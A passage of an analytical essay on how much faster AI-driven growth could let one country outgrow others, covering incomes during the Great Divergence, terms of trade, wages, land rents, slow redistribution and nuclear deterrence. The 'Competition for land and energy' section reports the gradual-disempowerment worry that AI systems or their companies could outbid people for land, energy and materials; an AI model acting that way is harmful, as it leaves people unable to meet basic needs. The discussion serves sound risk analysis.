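Even if governments divided space proportionally, each country's portion would depend heavily on when they agreed to the division. A country with China's 1820 share would receive a third of the resources under an agreement made before the divergence, but only 4.5% under one made afterwards. MacAskill and Moorhouse favor reaching international agreements well in advance. They also argue that if the law clearly forbade exclusive claims, other countries would be more likely to intervene while they were still strong enough.

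## Whether those who lose share still gain in absolute terms

A country can lose most of its share of world output while its people become richer, stay as they were or become poorer. The growth gap determines how fast the share falls, but income depends on the country's own growth. At a gap of 20 points, a laggard falls from China's 1820 share to its 1950 share in 11.7 years in every row of this table:

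| Laggard's growth | Leader's growth | Laggard's output after 11.7 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 3.2 times as large |
| 2% | 22% | 26% larger |
| 0% | 20% | unchanged |
| −2% | 18% | 21% smaller |

### Incomes between 1820 and 1950

People often assume that the losers of the Great Divergence gained anyway, because the Industrial Revolution eventually made almost everyone richer. Up to 1950, this was false for China and barely true for India. Maddison gives these figures for the main regions that lost share, with incomes per person in 1990 dollars and a 1950 share for China slightly above the 4.5% in *The World Economy, 1–2001 AD*:

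| | Share of world output, 1820 and 1950 | Income, 1820 | Income, 1950 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 32.9% to 4.6% | 600 | 448 | −25% |
| India | 16.0% to 4.2% | 533 | 619 | +16% |
| Rest of Asia, without Japan | 7.4% to 6.8% | 578 | 924 | +60% |
| Africa | 4.5% to 3.8% | 421 | 890 | +111% |

India's gain was about 0.1% a year, too slow for anyone to notice in a lifetime. Africa doubled its income while losing share, but its share fell only slightly. China and India account for about 97% of the share that regions lost in this period.

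Poor countries as a group did better than either, and their average income rose from $578 to $1,094. But the group includes Latin America and the Soviet Union, which gained share, so its average is a poor guide to how the losers fared. China's figure for 1950 is unusually low because war had left East Asian incomes well below their earlier level. Some of the fall is therefore due to war damage, which a different end date would partly exclude.

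The large gains came later. Between 1950 and 2003, income per person rose more than tenfold in China and three and a half times in India. Technologies from the leading countries helped make this possible, so the losers eventually benefited from the Industrial Revolution, though in China's case the benefit came several generations after the loss began.

### What compression does to slow gains

If China had grown by 2% a year per person from 1820 to 1950, its people would have ended the period about 13 times richer, even if the rest of the world had grown fast enough to take the same share from them. Most people would probably accept that bargain. With a wider growth gap, the same loss leaves much less time for income to grow:

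| Growth gap (points) | Years for China's loss | Income gain at 2% a year | Growth needed to double income during the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 130 | 13-fold | 0.5% |
| 20 | 11.7 | 26% | 5.9% |
| 50 | 4.7 | 10% | 15% |
| 100 | 2.3 | 5% | 30% |

Compression doesn't make the laggard poorer at any given date. After 130 years of 2% growth, its people are 13 times as rich in every row. But the laggard now loses share first and makes nearly all of its gain afterwards. While the gain is still small, it has little extra income to make up for whatever it has lost by having a smaller share.

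The laggard would gain as much as in the slow case only if its growth rate rose in proportion to the growth gap. With a gap of 20 percentage points, it would have to grow about 22% a year while the leader grew 42%.

### Gains for late adopters

A lagging country can grow this way if it gets the new technology too. In Latham-Proença's central case, developing countries' average income still rises about fivefold in 25 years, even though AI's growth boost reaches them ten years late. The table compares this with two other paths for the same countries, using the note's equations and its assumption of 2.5% ordinary growth. Starting income is set to 1.

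| Year | Without AI | Ten years late | Without delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 15 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 |
| 20 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 10 |
| 25 | 1.9 | 5.2 | 26 |

Late adopters' average income rises from $4,200 to about $22,000 despite the delay. It would reach only $7,800 without AI, but about $108,000 if the boost arrived on time. Late adopters therefore end up almost three times as rich as they would have been without AI, but with only about a fifth of what they would have earned without the delay.

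For the first 15 years, however, the late adopters gain almost nothing from AI. By the end of that period, more than half of the eventual cumulative gap has opened. Any harm the leader's growth does to them in those years comes before they benefit.

Latham-Proença leaves out trade, capital flows and the ownership of AI, all of which could change the result. Capital flows would probably make the result worse. Coefficient Giving expects money to flow from poor countries to rich ones during the takeoff, which would raise interest rates in the poor ones. If savers could earn 40% a year in the leading country, as in Korinek and Suh's model, a government that had to refinance debts worth half its country's output at that rate would owe a fifth of output in interest every year.

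### Cheaper imports and shares at current prices

A country can also gain from the leader's growth without adopting anything, because the leader's goods become cheaper. Suppose a leader makes 100 robots, a laggard grows 100 tons of coffee, and a ton of coffee buys one robot, so each country has half of their combined output. The leader then makes ten times as many robots, and a ton of coffee now buys five.

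The leader's share is now 91% at the old prices but 67% at the new ones, because 1,000 robots are now worth only 200 tons of coffee. The coffee growers produce no more than before, but they can buy five robots for what one used to cost. If the price of robots had fallen to a tenth of its old level, the leader's share would still be half, and its customers would have gained as much as the leader.

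Maddison's shares, like the 91%, are measured at constant prices. Constant-price shares are a better guide to how many robots a country could send to a war or use to build factories, while current-price shares are better for judging how much of other people's land, labor or coffee it could buy.

Acemoglu and Ventura (2002), in *The World Income Distribution*, estimated how much of a country's growth passes to its customers. They compared growth between 1965 and 1985 with changes in the terms of trade, the price of a country's exports relative to its imports. The raw data show no link between the two. But a country has to cut its prices to sell more of the same products, and can keep them up if it invents new ones. To isolate growth from making more of the same products, they used the tendency of countries to grow faster when they start out poor for their level of schooling and health. An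 extra percentage point of such growth went with a fall of 0.6 points in the terms of trade.

Their estimate implies that a 20-point gap in the quantity of goods is about a 12-point gap at current prices, so China's loss would take 19 years instead of 11.7. In their model, countries export about 30% of their income. A laggard whose production never grew would become about 2% richer each year just from cheaper imports.

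Economists still dispute the estimate, and it comes from countries that grew at ordinary speeds. AI would probably also lead to many new products, and the leader could keep their prices high. So the 12 points are best read as an example of how large the effect could be.

Acemoglu and Ventura also conclude that any amount of trade is enough to give all countries the same growth rate in the long run. In their model, a country that saves more than others keeps lowering its own export prices until further investment no longer pays. But with their central values, a country closes only about 1.1% of the distance to its long-run position each year, or about 3% if the world economy were growing by 18%. Most of a loss that takes 12 or 19 years would therefore happen before falling prices could stop it. Falling prices also wouldn't protect an owner who sells the same goods in the same market as a richer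 rival, because both get the same price.

Cheap imports help only people who have something to sell to pay for them. Coefficient Giving imagines very cheap electric cars and pills that cure every disease, but notes that poor countries would still need income to buy them.

### How a country can become poorer

The coffee growers gained because nobody had found a substitute for coffee. For much of the nineteenth century, exporters of raw materials were in a similar position, and their goods became more expensive relative to manufactures. Between the 1870s and the First World War, the trend reversed. *Terms of Trade and North South Relations* (2026) describes the Prebisch–Singer hypothesis, which grew out of such reversals and holds that developing countries that export raw materials grow more slowly when the prices of those materials fall relative to those of manufactures.

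In *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) show how AI could cause a reversal of this kind. In their simplest model, one country lives by exporting a natural resource, and richer countries combine that resource with skilled labor to make everything else. The exporter's income is the resource's share of world output times world output. If a new technology halves that share, the exporter becomes poorer unless world output doubles.

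In the model, output would normally rise far too little to offset the exporter's loss of share. With 100 units of skilled labor and 50 of the resource, a fall in the resource's share from 20% to 10% raises world output by only 7%, from 87 to 93, and cuts the exporter's income by 46%, from 17.4 to 9.3. The exporter would gain only if the resource were extremely scarce, because a technology that used less of it would then raise world output a great deal.

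The same argument applies to countries that export clothes or simple electronics made with cheap labor. If machines can sew more cheaply, these countries earn less for every shirt, even as the world becomes richer overall. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that a country close to subsistence could fall below it. But the result depends on what AI replaces and what it needs more of, so they expect oil exporters to fare very differently from exporters of rare earth metals.

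A country can limit its losses by trading less and producing more for itself. If it has the farmland and energy to feed and house its people as it did before, it loses only what it used to gain from trade when export prices fall. This does little for an oil exporter that imports its food, or for a city family that owns neither land nor machines.

### Falling wages

Labor is the main thing most people have to sell. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that pay for labor has been about 60% of US GDP for over a century. It describes a path on which wages first rise and then collapse before automation is complete.

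In the model behind Latham-Proença's note, workers as a group earn a fraction of output equal to the fraction of tasks that people still do. If machines go from doing 50% of tasks to 75%, workers' fraction halves, so wages rise only if output more than doubles. This is quite possible, because each remaining worker has more machines to work with. If machines then go from 75% of tasks to 95%, output has to rise fivefold to keep wages where they were. Going from 95% to 99% would require another fivefold rise. Rising wages early on are therefore weak evidence that wages will keep rising.

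But Korinek and Stiglitz point out that new technology also makes investment more profitable, so owners build more machines, which can raise the demand for workers again. If capital and labor were the only inputs, and savers required the same return as before, workers would eventually be better off. This may not hold if production also needs land or minerals whose supply is fixed. The owners of those resources may then take all the gains and some of what workers earned before. If machines replace labor completely, all the long-run gains go to the owners of natural resources.

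### Competition for land and energy

People can also become poorer if the scarce resources they buy become more expensive. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose economic influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Relative disempowerment could become absolute if, for example, AI systems or the companies running them outbid people for land, energy and raw materials.

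Suppose everyone spends the same fraction of income on land, and the laggard's people rent all the land they use. Since the amount of land is fixed, rents rise as fast as total world income. With a 20-point gap, the laggard's income rises by 26% during a loss of share like China's, but rents rise about ninefold. If people spend a tenth of their income on land, their cost of living rises by about 25%, which wipes out almost all the gain. If they spend a third, they end up 40% poorer.

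The speed of the loss matters a great deal here. This table gives the highest fraction of income that people can spend on land without becoming poorer by the end of the loss, if their income grows by 2% a year:

| Growth gap (points) | Years for China's loss | Highest fraction spent on land |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 130 | 57% |
| 20 | 11.7 | 10% |
| 50 | 4.7 | 4% |
| 100 | 2.3 | 2% |

Rent, food and heating take more than a tenth of most household budgets, though land and fuel make up only part of their cost. At the historical speed, almost everyone would have gained. At 20 points the outcome is close, and at 100 points most tenants would lose.

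The calculation probably overstates the danger, because it treats all land as one market. A solar farm in a desert doesn't compete for land with an apartment in Lagos, and governments can reserve land for housing and farming. Energy is also less scarce than land, since a growing economy can build many more solar panels before it reaches the limits described earlier. But panels take time to build, so the leader's demand for power could grow faster than the supply for a few years.

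Kulveit and colleagues also worry that companies would stop making goods for people if people accounted for only a tiny part of the world's spending. This seems less likely by itself. If a chip factory opens next to a bakery and the bakery's customers still spend as much on bread, the bakery can stay open unless the factory drives up its rent and electricity bill. The danger therefore depends mostly on the price of scarce resources.

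### Who owns the scarce assets

Rising rents make tenants poorer and landowners richer. Suppose world output is 100 and one country's people earn 33 of it. They earn 30 from their work and machines and 3 from land, because they own a third of the world's land and landowners receive about a tenth of all income. The rest of the world then grows until total output reaches 700, while the country's income from work and machines stays at 30. Its income from land rises from 3 to 23, bringing its total income to 53. Its share of world income has fallen below 8%, but its people are about 60% richer. If foreigners had owned the land, the country's people would still earn 30, but the rents they pay would have risen sevenfold.

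Ownership is also the main point of dispute between Kulveit and colleagues and their critics. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts that people would no longer earn wages but denies that humanity as a whole would become poor, because by default people would own the machines. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would go to their human owners. If they did earn wages, competition between easily copied systems would push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. People could also have their own AI systems invest for them, as long as those systems were reliable.

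This is a good reply to the claim that everyone would lose, but it is much less informative about how most people would fare. Davidson concedes that only a small fraction of people own significant capital and that wealth would become very concentrated. A person with no wage and no assets gains nothing from someone else owning the machines.

Kulveit answers in the comments that even savers may not be safe, because it is hard to own a piece of the whole economy when the most valuable companies are new and privately held. Another commenter noted that most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way at the time to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Property and taxes also depend on a state that enforces them, though Davidson replies that this is already true. But states today also need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so governments have a reason to keep them educated and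 reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues expect this reason to weaken if AI does the work and generates the tax revenue.

Davidson suggests that governments could tax AI, give everyone some capital and let them spend only the income from it. People who spent all of that income would still lose share to those who reinvested, but they would have something to live on without a job. They would also need to own some land, or investments that rise with land prices, to be safe from rising rents.

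A government can tax the winners and compensate the losers if both live under its laws, but Korinek and Stiglitz note that no institution can do this across borders on a large scale. They propose international tax rules that would let countries tax the digital companies that sell to their citizens. Even then, a poor country could tax only what its people bought, which might be very little.

Whether a country gains also depends on who owns the factories it hosts. Even if most new factories are outside the United States, *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* leaves open whether American companies would gradually buy them. A country that sold its factories, mines and land early in the transition would be paid at pre-boom prices, and the later profits and rents would go to the new owners.

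## Politics, construction and war under faster growth

A wider growth gap speeds up only the processes that depend on growth. At gaps of 20 to 100 percentage points, China would lose share 11 to 56 times as fast as it did between 1820 and 1950, but children would take just as long to grow up. A ten-year process took up 8% of those 130 years. At a gap of 20 points, the same loss would take 11.7 years, and a ten-year process would take up 85% of that time. At 100 points, the process would last more than four times as long as the loss.

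### Processes that keep their length

The table shows how long several processes take, as a percentage of the time China's loss takes at each growth gap. Where the figure is above 100%, the loss is over before the process ends.

| Process | Years | 1.8 points | 20 points | 50 points | 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One human generation | 25 | 19% | 214% | 534% | 1,070% |
| Training an American doctor, from college to the end of a short residency | 11 | 8% | 94% | 235% | 470% |
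| Building the Vogtle 3 nuclear reactor in Georgia, 2013–2023 | 10 | 8% | 85% | 214% | 427% |
| Negotiating the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, 1973–1982 | 9 | 7% | 77% | 192% | 385% |
| One US presidential term | 4 | 3% | 34% | 85% | 171% |
| Building TSMC's first chip factory in Arizona, 2021–2024 | 3.5 | 3% | 30% | 75% | 150% |

Suppose a president takes office in a country that produces 32.9% of world output, as China did in 1820. If the country's growth trails the rest of the world's by the historical gap, its share falls to 31% by the end of a four-year term. With a gap of 20 percentage points a year, its share falls to 18%, with 50 points to 6%, and with 100 points to less than 1%.

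Some of these processes could become shorter. Nobody can raise a child in much less than eighteen years, but part of the ten years spent building a reactor goes to redesigns and late parts, which better planning might avoid. A term of office limits how soon voters can replace a leader, but the leader can act quickly during it. In March 2020, the United States enacted about $2 trillion of pandemic relief two weeks after the president declared an emergency.

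### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine all the scientific, technological and political changes of 1925–2025 happening in the ten years after 1925. Astronauts land on the Moon in mid-1929. The Second World War lasts about seven months, and the Manhattan Project takes three months to produce the bomb that destroys Hiroshima. The Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

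This tenfold speed-up is close to the compression factor at a gap of 20 points. If a century of growth at 2% a year happened in a decade, the economy would grow by 20% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse are more cautious, and expect a century of technological progress to more than double incomes. Doubling incomes in ten years takes growth of only 7% a year, so fast technological progress doesn't guarantee a 20-point gap.

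MacAskill and Moorhouse expect asymmetric acceleration, in which technology speeds up while people think, learn and negotiate at their old pace. If everything sped up equally, including human thought, history would take the same course in less time. They compare asymmetric acceleration to a world in which technology advances at its usual speed but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. By the same calculation, the waking day would shrink to 36 minutes at the compression factor for 50 points and to 18 minutes at the factor for 100.

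The missile crisis is the least convincing part of the comparison. Diplomats could still take 13 days over one crisis even if factories grew faster, so a president wouldn't have to decide in 20 minutes. The greater danger is that crises would come closer together. In the compressed century, the world comes close to nuclear war more than once a year, so a government would have to deal with the next emergency before it had learned much from the last.

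### Which decisions AI could speed up

AI would speed up some kinds of research much more than others. Mathematicians can work without laboratories, and some biologists can replace experiments with simulations. But in an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill gave the example of a trial on how diet early in life affects life expectancy, which would ideally take 70 years however clever the researchers were.

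MacAskill and Moorhouse think people can safely leave some problems to later AI. There is little point in searching for new drugs by hand if AI will soon search much faster. They are less willing to wait where progress depends on people agreeing or learning. Governments can take years to negotiate a treaty, and superintelligent advisers might not speed this up much. If people remain in charge, they also need time to understand what they are deciding.

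AI might still shorten part of a negotiation. Governments often hide how much they would concede, which can prevent a deal that both sides would accept. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI delegates could share these secrets, agree on terms and then forget everything except the agreement. But legislators would have to approve it.

Rob Wiblin, who interviewed MacAskill, asked whether Congress could meet around the clock. MacAskill thought this was possible but would fall far short of what was needed. Meeting for all 168 hours of the week instead of 40 would multiply the time for debate by 4.2, while the loss of share at 20 points runs 11 times as fast as in history.

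Some agreements are possible only before anyone knows who will win. The United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits of superintelligence. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that both should prefer a guaranteed 20% of future resources to a 20% chance of controlling everything. A country that has already won no longer has this reason to sign. If two economies started out equal and one grew 20 percentage points a year faster, it would produce 60% of their combined output after two years. After nine years, the time it took to negotiate the Law of the Sea, it would produce 86%.

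### Slow taxation and redistribution

Under faster growth, a laggard loses more share while its government prepares a response. In the earlier example of two groups of owners, consumers who started with a third of all capital could keep that share if the state immediately began taxing the savers and investing the money for the consumers. If the legislature takes four years to pass the tax, the consumers' share falls to about 20%, and the tax then keeps it there.

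International taxes may take longer. The OECD began its project on tax avoidance by multinational companies in 2013, and the first countries applied the resulting minimum tax in 2024. After an eleven-year delay, the consumers would own only 6.5% of the capital. To restore their original one-third share, the state would have to transfer more than a quarter of the savers' capital to them. Such a transfer would be much harder to pass than the original tax, and the savers would have far more money to spend opposing it.

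### Slow construction

Slow processes also hold back the leader. The growth rule for fully automated economies assumed that new capital starts producing as soon as someone pays for it. If construction takes T years, the factories that open today are the ones people paid for T years ago, when output was smaller. The rule then becomes:

growth rate = reinvestment rate × output per unit of capital × e^(−growth rate × T) − depreciation

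The table applies this to Korinek and Suh's fully automated economy, with a laggard that grows by 2%.

| Construction time (years) | Leader's growth | Growth gap (points) | Years for China's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.0% | 16.0 | 15 |
| 1 | 14.3% | 12.3 | 19 |
| 2 | 12.0% | 10.0 | 23 |
| 4 | 9.3% | 7.3 | 32 |
| 10 | 5.8% | 3.8 | 62 |

Ten years is too long an average, because most machines take months to make and few buildings take as long as a reactor. But even an average of one or two years lengthens the loss considerably.

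Construction time matters more in faster economies because output grows more during construction. With the same depreciation, an economy that would otherwise grow by 100% a year grows by only 54% if construction takes one year. *The AI Industrial Explosion* already allows for construction delays in its estimates, but gaps near 100 percentage points would require most things to be built in much less than a year.

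### The normal-technology view

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even after a company has built its machines, people have to reorganize their work around them. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to spread as those did, while people and organizations adapt. They find that in areas where mistakes endanger lives, the use of AI trails its invention by decades.

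Electricity shows how large this effect can be. Edison's first power stations opened in the early 1880s, but American factories saw their big productivity gains only in the 1920s. Owners had to redesign the buildings and the flow of work before electric motors were much better than steam engines.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, make the case for AI that keeps improving quickly, but they still expect human and organizational change to limit the pace of its effects more than the technology does. In medicine, for example, AI may discover drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the risk of harming patients.

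If such bottlenecks held the leader's growth to 5% a year while the laggard grew by 2%, a loss as large as China's would take 78 years. This possibility is the best argument that the conversion table will never apply.

Kapoor and colleagues don't treat the bottlenecks as permanent. They ask whether computer simulations could replace some drug tests and whether regulators could work differently. They also criticize people who defend existing institutions for their own sake. Their argument therefore supports a slow start more strongly than it supports permanently slow growth.

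MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that a few slow fields can't hold back technology as a whole. Even with no progress in medicine, fast progress in computing and mathematics could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. This argument is stronger for technology than for output, because production often needs several inputs at once. If a company has ten times as many chips but only twice as much electricity, it can run only twice as many chips.

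Slow institutions could also create a growth gap between countries. If one government approves power stations and drugs in months while another takes years, the first country's economy may grow faster even though both have the same AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that authoritarian countries would gain this advantage by ignoring environmental rules.

### Companies that bypass slow institutions

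Founders of a new company can design its factory around robots from the first day and let AI make most of the decisions, without waiting for an old company to reorganize. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that companies might move quite quickly from human to AI management. Governments would probably be much slower, because of data privacy, procurement rules and doubts about whether AI should hold political power at all.

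An AI-run company would still need building permits, a connection to the power grid, customers, and AI that can manage a business. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. Running a company is at least as open-ended, though AI is improving so quickly that this evidence may soon be out of date.

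If companies speed up and governments don't, the leader's growth will rise, but the taxes that could share the gains will arrive as late as before. This is worse for the laggards than if everything were slow.

### Conquest in the Great Divergence

China and India lost wars as well as output. In 1842, after the First Opium War, Britain forced China to sign the Treaty of Nanjing, which required it to give up Hong Kong, open five ports to trade and pay an indemnity. The treaty was the first of what Chinese historians call the unequal treaties. The British East India Company controlled most of India by 1818, directly or through dependent princes.

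These defeats came too early for a lost share of output to explain them. India still produced 16% of world output in 1820. If China's share fell steadily between Maddison's figures for 1820 and 1870, it was still about 25% in 1842, nearly four times Britain's. Britain won with steamships and better guns, so military technology was a better predictor of who would win than output was.

### Nuclear deterrence

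Nuclear weapons further weaken the link between output and power. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* deliberately leaves out war. It suggests that a country could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to dominate the world completely, through growth alone.

Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, disputed this in an exchange that Davidson posted in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*. The American economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country. Before nuclear weapons, a country needed a large population and an advanced economy to defend itself. Now it needs a secure second strike, the ability to retaliate with devastating force after a nuclear attack.

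Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told 80,000 Hours that in a dispute between nuclear powers, the side that cares more and will run greater risks tends to win, even if it is poorer. They said threats work least well against a country's territory or the survival of its government, because it might use nuclear weapons to defend them.

The Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about countries with larger arsenals. Weapons that can deter an attack are poorly suited to forcing concessions from another country. Supporters of nuclear superiority dispute this, citing the Cuban Missile Crisis among other cases.

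Nuclear deterrence protects a country's borders better than it protects its share of world output. Russia could threaten nuclear war to deter an invasion, but it could hardly do so to stop the United States from building more factories. Deterrence also protects only some countries. China and India now have nuclear weapons, so they are less exposed than they were in the nineteenth century. Most of the poor countries that UNDP worries about have none, though some have nuclear-armed allies.

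### Whether technology could undo deterrence

Davidson accepted that leaving out nuclear weapons was an oversight, but gave two replies. One is that a country could dominate the long-run future without defeating anyone on Earth. If it controlled most of the resources in space, Russia and North Korea could keep their territory and still have only a tiny fraction of the total. The other, which Davidson calls more speculative, is that a huge economic lead would bring a huge technological lead, which would probably allow the leader at some point to remove its rivals' ability to strike back after a nuclear attack.

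Lalwani describes three ways an attacker could remove a rival's ability to launch a second strike. It could destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry the launch order, or build missile defenses that stop the retaliation.

Submarines make the first method very hard. Radar barely works in seawater, and submarines can hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so the attacker has to find every submarine at the same time. AI could combine faint signals from thousands of sensors, but the defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of submarines as decoys. Lalwani doubts that a president would believe an AI system that claimed to have located every Chinese weapon. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years.

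But a forecast of 20 years may assume that technology advances at its usual pace. If a century of progress happened in a decade, 20 years of progress would take only two. A technological lead would also matter more. If military technology sped up by the same factor as the loss of share, the seven-month lag between Chinese and American AI models would equal about six years of ordinary progress at a gap of 20 points, and 32 years at a gap of 100 points. One commenter on Davidson's post argues that a six-month lead would equal 50 years of ordinary progress if progress ran at 100 times its normal speed.

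A six-year lead may not be enough for one country to dominate another. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and still couldn't dominate the Soviet Union. A lead of several decades would be more like Britain's advantage over China in 1842.

A defender with good AI could speed up its own technology too. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, argues that today's nuclear weapons only buy time to develop a more secure second strike, and that countries without comparable AI won't manage this fast enough. Lalwani agrees that a very fast takeoff could change the calculation. But the attacker might have to build millions of sensors to cover the oceans, some of them in waters where rivals patrol and can sabotage them. If building the network took longer than the attacker's lead in AI lasted, the defender would have time to respond.

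The attempt could be dangerous even if it failed. In a summary of the interview, Rodriguez warns of arms races, riskier military postures and less time to respond to an apparent attack. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a country might strike first if it expected a rival to develop effective missile defenses.

A wide growth gap would give a lagging government that expected war much more reason to fight early. At the historical gap, the output of a laggard that waited ten years fell by about a sixth relative to everyone else's. At a gap of 20 percentage points, it would fall by 86%.
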